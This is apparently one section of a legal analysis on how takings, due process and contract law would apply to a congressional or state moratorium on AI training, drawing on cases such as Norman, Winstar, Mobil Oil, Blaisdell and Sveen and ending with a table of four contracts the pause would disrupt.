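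The landlords who fought the CDC's eviction ban have tried to extend *Cedar Point* further. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), they demanded compensation for having to house tenants who did not pay. A trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that an agency cannot take property on the government's behalf through an order it had no power to issue. The Federal Circuit revived it, 2 to 1. The majority held that the landlords could bring a takings claim even though the order was illegal, because the CDC's officials had acted in good faith and within their normal duties. It also thought forcing owners to keep occupants they had a right to remove could be a physical taking.

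*Darby* does not show that a pause would be a physical taking, because a pause would not put anyone in a company's buildings. The ruling let the landlords' case proceed but did not decide that they were owed compensation. In the same year a Ninth Circuit panel rejected a similar claim about Los Angeles's eviction ban, so courts disagree about such claims. But *Darby*'s reasoning on illegal orders could help AI companies. If an agency read an old statute too broadly and seized a model's weights, and a court later overturned the order, the company might still collect compensation for the time the order was in force.

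### Bump stocks and orders to delete

A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. For years, federal officials had told manufacturers that many models were legal. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the Trump administration reclassified them as machine guns, which federal law has mostly banned since 1986. The rule, issued in December 2018, gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks, without payment. Officials estimated that Americans owned as many as 520,000.

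Roy Lynn McCutchen and a Kentucky gun shop sued in the Court of Federal Claims for compensation for their bump stocks. The judge dismissed the suit in *McCutchen v. United States* (2019), holding that the government had acted to protect the public from a dangerous device and had not taken it for public use. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2021 for a narrower reason. It held that the owners had never had a secure right to keep their bump stocks, because the 1986 ban already existed when they bought them and officials had the power to interpret it.

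Judge Brantley Starr reached a different conclusion in *Lane v. United States* (2020), a similar suit in Texas, and refused to dismiss the case. The government claimed that it could ban dangerous property without payment under the police power, the general authority to protect health and safety. Starr replied that this power belongs to the states, and complained that the government seemed to believe it had "swallowed the states whole". Brandeis had answered a similar objection in the whisky case, but Starr's ruling shows that a judge might require the government to do more than invoke the police power.

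In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court then undermined the Federal Circuit's reasoning by holding 6 to 3 that bump stocks are not machine guns, which meant the 1986 law had never covered them. The justices interpreted only the statute and did not decide whether owners deserved compensation.

No earlier law made existing AI models illegal, so their owners clearly had a right to them when they trained them. To order those models deleted, the federal government would have to argue directly that it may destroy dangerous property without paying, an issue the Federal Circuit avoided. *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020) would help the government, because the Fourth Circuit upheld Maryland's own bump stock ban, 2 to 1, partly on the ground that owners did not have to give anything to the state or to anyone else. By that reasoning, an order to delete weights under supervision would be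 legally safer than an order to hand them over for destruction, though the company would lose the weights either way. The dissenting judge thought that a ban on owning an object is as much a taking as a seizure.

The government would have a much easier case if a company trained the model after Congress had banned such training, because the company would know it had no right to keep the result. The Supreme Court also held in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) that the government owes no compensation for property it lawfully confiscates because of a crime, even to an innocent co-owner like Tina Bennis, whose husband had used their car to meet a prostitute. A company that lost a valuable model over a minor breach could still argue that the forfeiture was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment.

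Regulators have already made companies delete models as a penalty. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Because the company agreed to the deletion, no judge had to consider whether it was a taking. The case suggests that deletion is a workable penalty when a company holds all the copies.

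Congress could therefore require companies to delete only the models they trained illegally, and to lock away older ones. A locked model would keep some of its value if the pause ended soon. Supporters of the pause might reasonably worry that a thief or a later government would unlock it. In that case, Congress could offer to pay for the deletion, and the dispute would be about the price rather than whether the order was constitutional.

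### Destroying property in an emergency

Governments have long destroyed property in emergencies without paying for it, and judges did not want fear of lawsuits to make officials hesitate. In 1788, an American court repeated a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor refused to pull down 40 wooden houses because he feared that the owners would sue him, and half the city burned.

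The Supreme Court applied the principle to wartime in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, US Army engineers blew up oil companies' storage depots so that the enemy could not use them. The government paid for the fuel and equipment it had used or destroyed but not for the depots, and the Court ruled 7 to 2 that it did not have to pay for them.

If an AI agent were attacking hospitals' computers, officials could probably order its developer to delete every running copy without owing compensation, much as they could pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Weights stored on a disconnected disk pose no comparable threat unless someone is about to steal them or restart the model. The old emergency rule would not cover an order to delete all advanced models because one might become dangerous next year.

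The Federal Circuit has refused to broaden the exception. In *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had deliberately burned timber on a company's land while fighting wildfires in California. The court rejected the government's argument that firefighting never requires compensation, and let the company try to prove that the danger had not been immediate enough to make the burning necessary. In 2024 Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch wrote that the Supreme Court had also never decided how far the exception applies when police wreck an innocent person's house while pursuing a fugitive.

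Congress should therefore separate emergency shutdowns from the pause. It could require officials to record the immediate danger and explain why disconnecting the model would not be enough. Those findings would also help if the company later sued, since a judge would be reviewing a decision that officials may have made in an hour.

### Sanders's plan to take half of the AI companies

Senator Sanders has also proposed that the government take 50 percent of the stock of major AI companies. He calls the plan a one-time tax and argues that the companies built their systems from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor at George Mason University, attacked the plan in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in June 2026. He writes that stock is private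 property and that seizing half of it is a taking, just as seizing half of a house would be. He cites the cable box in *Loretto* to show that even a small seizure is a taking.

Sanders's best defense is that he calls the plan a tax, because the Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings. Somin answers that the government could then take any house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land. He also stresses that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue. That answer is persuasive, because a tax normally lets the owner choose how to raise the money. The plan might fail even as a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population, and a tax on owning stock is probably direct.

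A pause would not give the government any stock, votes or profits. Somin opposes government control of AI but says that "restricting dangerous uses" is the right approach to its risks. He was not discussing a moratorium and might well oppose one, but his argument against confiscation does not apply to it. A pause would also cost taxpayers far less than confiscation. Half the stock of the $200 billion company in the previous section's example would be worth $100 billion, while a pause would cost the government at most $4.4 billion, if the developer won everything it asked for.

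The moratorium and public ownership could still become linked in court. If Congress paused development and then bought or seized shares whose price had fallen as a result, the companies would say that it had used the moratorium to lower the price. When courts calculate compensation, they generally ignore a fall in value caused by the government's own project, so the tactic might not save money. Supporters of a pause would do better to keep public ownership out of the bill.

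## Gold clauses, oil leases and the contracts a moratorium would break

A developer that had to stop training would still have contracts, which might include chip orders, data center leases and agreements to supply customers with its next model. A moratorium would make some of these contracts illegal to perform and others much less useful. The Contracts Clause would not help the company against an act of Congress, because it bars only states from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

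The framers aimed the clause at state legislatures. After the Revolution, several states let debtors postpone payments or pay in paper money that was losing value. The National Constitution Center explains that the clause reflected property owners' fear of more state laws that hurt creditors. But the framers gave Congress the power to pass bankruptcy laws, which cancel debts people have promised to pay.

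### What limits Congress instead

A company could still argue that a federal law broke its contracts so unfairly that it violated the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. Courts rarely accept this argument, even when Congress changes the consequences of something a company has already done.

In 1980, Congress required employers that left a shared pension plan to pay their share of its shortfall, which the remaining employers had previously had to cover. President Carter signed the law on September 26, but it applied to any employer that had left since April 29. R. A. Gray & Co., an Oregon construction firm, had left on June 1, and its pension plan billed it $201,359. The firm complained that the law interfered with its agreements with the carpenters' union.

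The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the firm in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. R. A. Gray & Co.* (1984). Justice Brennan wrote that Congress could rationally backdate the law to stop employers from leaving while it debated the bill. He refused to apply the Contracts Clause rules for state laws, noting that due process review of economic laws is "less searching". He also doubted that Congress had to give any warning, even if it added a backdating provision to a bill at the last minute.

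*Gray* would help Congress defend the wind-down rule suggested earlier, which would cover only training runs that began before the bill's introduction. But Congress could not imprison anyone for a run that was legal at the time, because Article I forbids ex post facto laws. Since 1798 the Court has applied that ban only to criminal laws.

The Court has occasionally held that Congress went too far in imposing liability for past conduct. Eastern Enterprises had stopped mining coal in 1965, though it owned a coal subsidiary until 1987. In 1992 Congress made the company pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before 1966. The parties estimated the total cost at $50 million to $100 million.

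In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices voted for the company but did not agree on a reason. Justice O'Connor wrote for four of them that the law took the company's property, because it imposed a severe, retroactive burden on a few companies that could not have anticipated it, and the burden was out of proportion to what they had done. Justice Kennedy thought the law violated due process but was not a taking. The four dissenters agreed that due process was the right test, but they thought the law was fair because Eastern had profited from the miners' work and had helped lead them to expect care in retirement.

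An AI pause would be nowhere near this limit because it would regulate what companies do from now on, even if it made their earlier purchases less valuable. O'Connor herself accepted that Congress has "considerable leeway" in economic matters, including the power to affect private contracts. *Eastern* would be more useful against a law that made developers pay for past conduct, such as one requiring them to compensate workers who had lost their jobs to models released years earlier.

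### How Congress canceled the gold clauses

The strongest precedent for breaking private contracts comes from the Great Depression. Nearly all American bonds then promised payment in gold coin of a fixed weight, to protect lenders if the dollar lost value. In early 1933 people were hoarding gold and sending it abroad, and President Roosevelt's administration was moving toward devaluing the dollar. These gold clauses were an obstacle, because a railroad collecting fares in devalued dollars would have needed many more of them to pay its debts.

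On June 5, 1933, Congress declared gold clauses contrary to public policy, including those in existing contracts. Borrowers could now pay their debts dollar for dollar in ordinary money. The following January, Roosevelt cut the amount of gold in a dollar by about 41 percent.

Norman C. Norman owned a Baltimore & Ohio Railroad bond with a $22.50 interest coupon due on February 1, 1934. He demanded $38.10 because the dollar's gold content had been cut, and it now took that much to equal the gold he had been promised. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against him 5 to 4. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that contracts "cannot fetter the constitutional authority of the Congress". Otherwise, people could put a subject beyond the reach of federal law by signing contracts about it before Congress acted.

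Norman's lawyers argued that Congress had canceled the clauses merely because they were numerous and inconvenient. Hughes thought their number was a good reason to act, because at least $75 billion of debt carried gold clauses, enough to obstruct the government's policy. He asked only whether canceling them was reasonably related to a legitimate goal, and left it to Congress to decide how necessary it was.

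AI companies would reply that the Constitution expressly lets Congress regulate the value of money, while a moratorium would rest on the commerce power. But Hughes took much of his reasoning from commerce cases. One of them arose from an 1871 train collision that injured Erasmus and Annie Mottley, who gave up their claims against the railroad in return for free travel for life. Congress banned most free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court held that the railroad no longer had to honor the deal. The Mottleys had already given up their claims, much as a developer might have paid in advance for computing it could no longer use for training.

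Some railroad bonds let their holders choose payment in Dutch guilders instead of dollars. In 1939 the Court held, in an opinion by Justice Black, that the 1933 resolution on gold clauses covered those bonds too. A developer therefore could not protect a training contract by adding a clause that required the work to continue whatever Congress did.

Four justices thought the 1935 decisions disastrous, and McReynolds warned in their dissent of "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of national obligations". Their view has not prevailed since, and the Court has kept quoting Hughes's sentence about fettering Congress. O'Connor repeated it in *Eastern*.

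### A contract that the government ended but did not take

A contract is property under the Takings Clause, so a company might concede that Congress could break its contract but demand compensation. The Omnia Commercial Company tried this after the First World War. It had the right to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from a Pittsburgh mill during 1918, at less than the market price. In October 1917, before the mill had delivered anything, the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the next year. It ordered the mill not to honor Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the plant if the mill disobeyed. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

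In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation for its lost steel contract. Justice Sutherland wrote that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which "was not appropriated but ended." If Omnia were right, he reasoned, the government would have had to pay for an "appalling number" of contracts whenever it took over a railroad or a factory in wartime.

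An AI pause would be an easier case for the government than *Omnia*, because it would not take anything comparable to the steel. But the government would have to pay if it took over a contract for its own use. In 1924, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken a buyer's contract when it seized the buyer's half-built ship. Officials had taken the buyer's place under the contract, gaining the benefit of its earlier payments and a price well below the market. Holmes reached a similar result in 1931 for a paper company that lost its water supply at Niagara Falls when the War Department requisitioned the electric power generated there. A developer would have a strong claim under these cases if Congress halted its training and then gave the developer's reserved cloud capacity to a government laboratory.

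### When the government breaks its own promise

The government had also sold bonds with gold clauses, and the justices treated those differently. John Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond from the First World War and demanded $16,931.25 for it. On the same day as *Norman*, eight of the nine justices agreed that Congress could not cancel the government's own promise to him. But Hughes refused him the extra money. Perry had not shown that his $10,000 bought any less than before, so paying him more would have been an "unjustified enrichment". Later that year, Congress withdrew its consent to most future lawsuits over gold clauses in federal bonds.

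Companies that could prove a loss did much better in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators lacked the money to close every failing institution, so they persuaded healthier ones to take some over. The buyers took on debts larger than the assets they received, and in return regulators promised to let them count the difference as capital for many years. Congress ended that treatment in 1989. Three institutions sued, including two that regulators had seized because they no longer had enough capital.

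The Supreme Court held 7 to 2 that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts. In the main opinion, Justice Souter did not question Congress's right to change the rules, but he read the contracts as making the government bear the cost of a change. Glendale Federal, the one institution that had survived, eventually recovered about $381 million.

The case most like a moratorium concerned oil leases off North Carolina. In 1981 Mobil and Marathon each paid more than $78 million for the right to explore and drill there, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *High court upholds damages due oil firms for voided leases* (2000). They still needed permits, but the government had promised to judge their plans under existing law. In August 1990 Congress barred the Interior Department from approving any exploration plan there for at least 13 months, while experts studied the environmental risks.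 The companies submitted their plan two days later, and the department declined to approve it.

In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), Breyer wrote for eight justices that the government had to return the whole $156 million. The companies were asking for their money back, not for lost profits, so it did not matter that they might never have obtained the other permits. When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, the government tried to pay less because oil prices had fallen and the leases had lost value. The court rejected that argument too, in an opinion reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (2000).

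### Federal contracts with AI companies

AI companies also do business with the government. In July 2025, the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a moratorium stopped a company from doing such work, the government would probably raise the sovereign acts defense. Under this rule, the government does not owe damages when a general law it makes for the public interferes with one of its own contracts.

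The leading example is *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). A merchant had bought silk from the Army, which promised to ship it promptly. The government, which was also running the railroads, temporarily stopped all freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his arrived. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover his loss, because the shipping ban applied to everyone. After the September 11 attacks, the Army shut a contractor out of a building site at Fort Benning for 41 days while a Ranger regiment prepared to leave for Afghanistan. The Federal Circuit held in 2008 that the government did not have to pay for the delay.

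A nationwide limit on training would probably qualify as a general law, since most of the work it stopped would have nothing to do with federal contracts. The defense would be much weaker if Congress canceled only the Pentagon's AI projects. In *Winstar*, Justice Souter wrote that the government loses the defense when a substantial part of a law's effect is to free the government from its own promises. No majority joined that part of his opinion, but it fits the purpose of the defense.

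Courts do not read a contract as limiting Congress's power unless its terms do so unmistakably, and an agreement to buy a model contains no promise that training will remain legal. A developer could ask for a clause requiring the government to cover its costs if Congress banned the work, and *Winstar* suggests a court would enforce it.

Even then, the company would probably not recover its expected profits. Most federal purchase contracts let the agency end them "for convenience", meaning whenever doing so is in the government's interest. The agency then pays for the work already done, a reasonable profit on that work and some of the costs of stopping, but not the profit the company would have made on the remaining work.

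*Mobil Oil* is more relevant to deals in which a company pays the government. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers. If a developer paid in advance for a long lease there and Congress then passed Sanders's March bill to halt data center construction, the developer would ask for its money back, as the oil companies did. The government would answer that the data center ban was nationwide, while the 1990 law covered only waters off North Carolina. A judge would look closely at what the lease said about later changes in the law. The Energy Department could avoid much of this dispute by stating in its leases that the developer bears the risk of a moratorium.

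### If a state imposed the pause

The Contracts Clause would apply if California or New York passed its own moratorium. Three disputes from Minnesota show how courts would judge it.

During the Depression, Minnesota let judges give homeowners more time to save their houses after a foreclosure. John and Rosella Blaisdell got an extension until May 1935, on the condition that they pay $40 a month toward taxes, insurance and the mortgage. The lender argued that the law had rewritten its contract. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld the law 5 to 4. Hughes, again writing for the majority, relied on the economic emergency, the reasonable payments to the lender and the law's short duration.

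The modern test comes from *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary of his life insurance. Minnesota later passed a law that automatically removed a former spouse as beneficiary after a divorce. The couple divorced in 2007, and Sveen died four years later without changing the policy. The Court upheld the law 8 to 1. Justice Kagan explained that judges first ask whether a state law substantially impairs a contract and, if it does, whether the law is a reasonable way to advance a significant public purpose. Minnesota's law did not substantially impair the contract, because it probably did what most divorced people want and Sveen could have restored Melin by sending in a form.

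A state AI pause would probably not pass so easily, because a company could not undo it by filing a form. A contract to train a large model would become worthless for as long as the pause lasted. The state would have to defend the pause at the second step, where its length and conditions would matter.

Minnesota had difficulty at that step during the pandemic. Governor Tim Walz stopped most evictions for more than a year, and a landlord sued. In *Heights Apartments v. Walz* (2022), the Eighth Circuit held that the landlord had a plausible Contracts Clause claim and let the case continue. Unlike the Blaisdells, tenants did not have to show a judge that they needed help or pay anything while they stayed. The court did not decide whether the ban was unconstitutional, and the Ninth Circuit had refused to block a similar ban in Los Angeles in 2021.

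A state pause with a fixed end date and good evidence of danger would probably survive a Contracts Clause challenge. The Supreme Court has not struck down a state law for breaking private contracts since 1978. AI companies would probably have a stronger case if they argued that the state was interfering with interstate commerce, or that its law conflicted with a federal one.

### Who pays for four broken contracts

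Suppose Congress bans large training runs for 18 months but lets companies keep selling models they already released. A developer ("the lab") has four contracts when the ban begins.

| Contract | Terms | Is performance still legal? | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order | $1 billion of chips, due in three months | Yes | The lab |
| Cloud lease | $40 million a month for three years | Yes | The lab |
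| Customer contract | $50 million for a new large model, $10 million paid in advance | No | Shared by lab and customer |
| Federal contract | $200 million for a new large model, $60 million spent by the lab, $40 million paid | No | Shared by lab and government |

State law would govern the first three contracts. It generally excuses a party from a promise that a new law has made illegal to keep, under a rule called impossibility or impracticability. In *Omnia*, Sutherland cited an English case in which the British government had requisitioned wheat from a warehouse. The sellers could no longer deliver it and owed the buyer no damages. A contract may also contain a force majeure clause, which lists events, such as wars or government orders, that excuse the parties. Courts usually follow such a clause even if the ordinary rule would produce a different result.

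The lab could not easily escape the chip order, because the chip maker could still deliver and the lab could still pay. The lab might argue that the ban had frustrated the purpose of the purchase, but it could still put the chips to other uses. If the ban reduced the market price of the chips to $700 million, the lab would lose $300 million, whether it took the chips and resold them or refused them and owed the chip maker the difference. A force majeure clause might help, though many do not excuse a duty to pay.

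The chip maker would bear more of the loss if Congress also banned delivery of the chips. It would not owe damages, but it would have to find another buyer and usually return most of the lab's deposit.

The cloud lease resembles the one in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a California Supreme Court case. In August 1941, a car dealer leased a lot in Beverly Hills to sell new cars. The following January, the federal government severely restricted sales of new cars because of the war. The dealer moved out, but the court held that he still owed rent because he could have sold the few new cars the rules allowed or used the lot for another business. The landlord had offered to let him do so at a lower rent. The court also thought he could have foreseen the restrictions when he signed the lease, since the country was already preparing for war. A lab that signed a cloud lease in late 2026, with moratorium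 bills before Congress, would face the same objection. If it could earn $25 million a month by using the space for other work, it would lose $15 million a month, or $270 million over the 18 months.

Under the customer contract, the lab would not owe damages for failing to deliver a model it could not legally train, unless it had promised to deliver or pay damages even if the law prevented training. It would normally have to return the $10 million and would lose the other $40 million it had expected. A 120-day freeze might only postpone delivery, because courts often treat a short interruption as a delay and leave the contract in force.

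If a court later struck down the moratorium, the customer might argue that the lab should have ignored it. The Uniform Commercial Code, whose sales rules nearly every state has adopted, protects a seller of goods who complied in good faith with a government order that turned out to be invalid. A custom AI model may not count as goods, but a judge would probably apply the same reasoning.

Federal law would govern the last contract. The contract's standard clauses would excuse a delay caused by an act of Congress, so the agency could not hold the lab in default. If the agency ended the contract for convenience, the lab could claim the $20 million it had spent but not yet recovered, plus a reasonable profit on the finished work. If the agency left the contract in place and waited for the ban to end, the lab might have to pay its idle staff itself, as the contractor at Fort Benning had to absorb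 the cost of its delay.

After *Norman*, Congress could probably write the moratorium to let developers cancel chip orders and cloud leases for a fixed fee, such as 10 percent of the remaining price. That would shift much of the loss from developers to chip makers and cloud companies, which would then have more reason to lobby against the bill.
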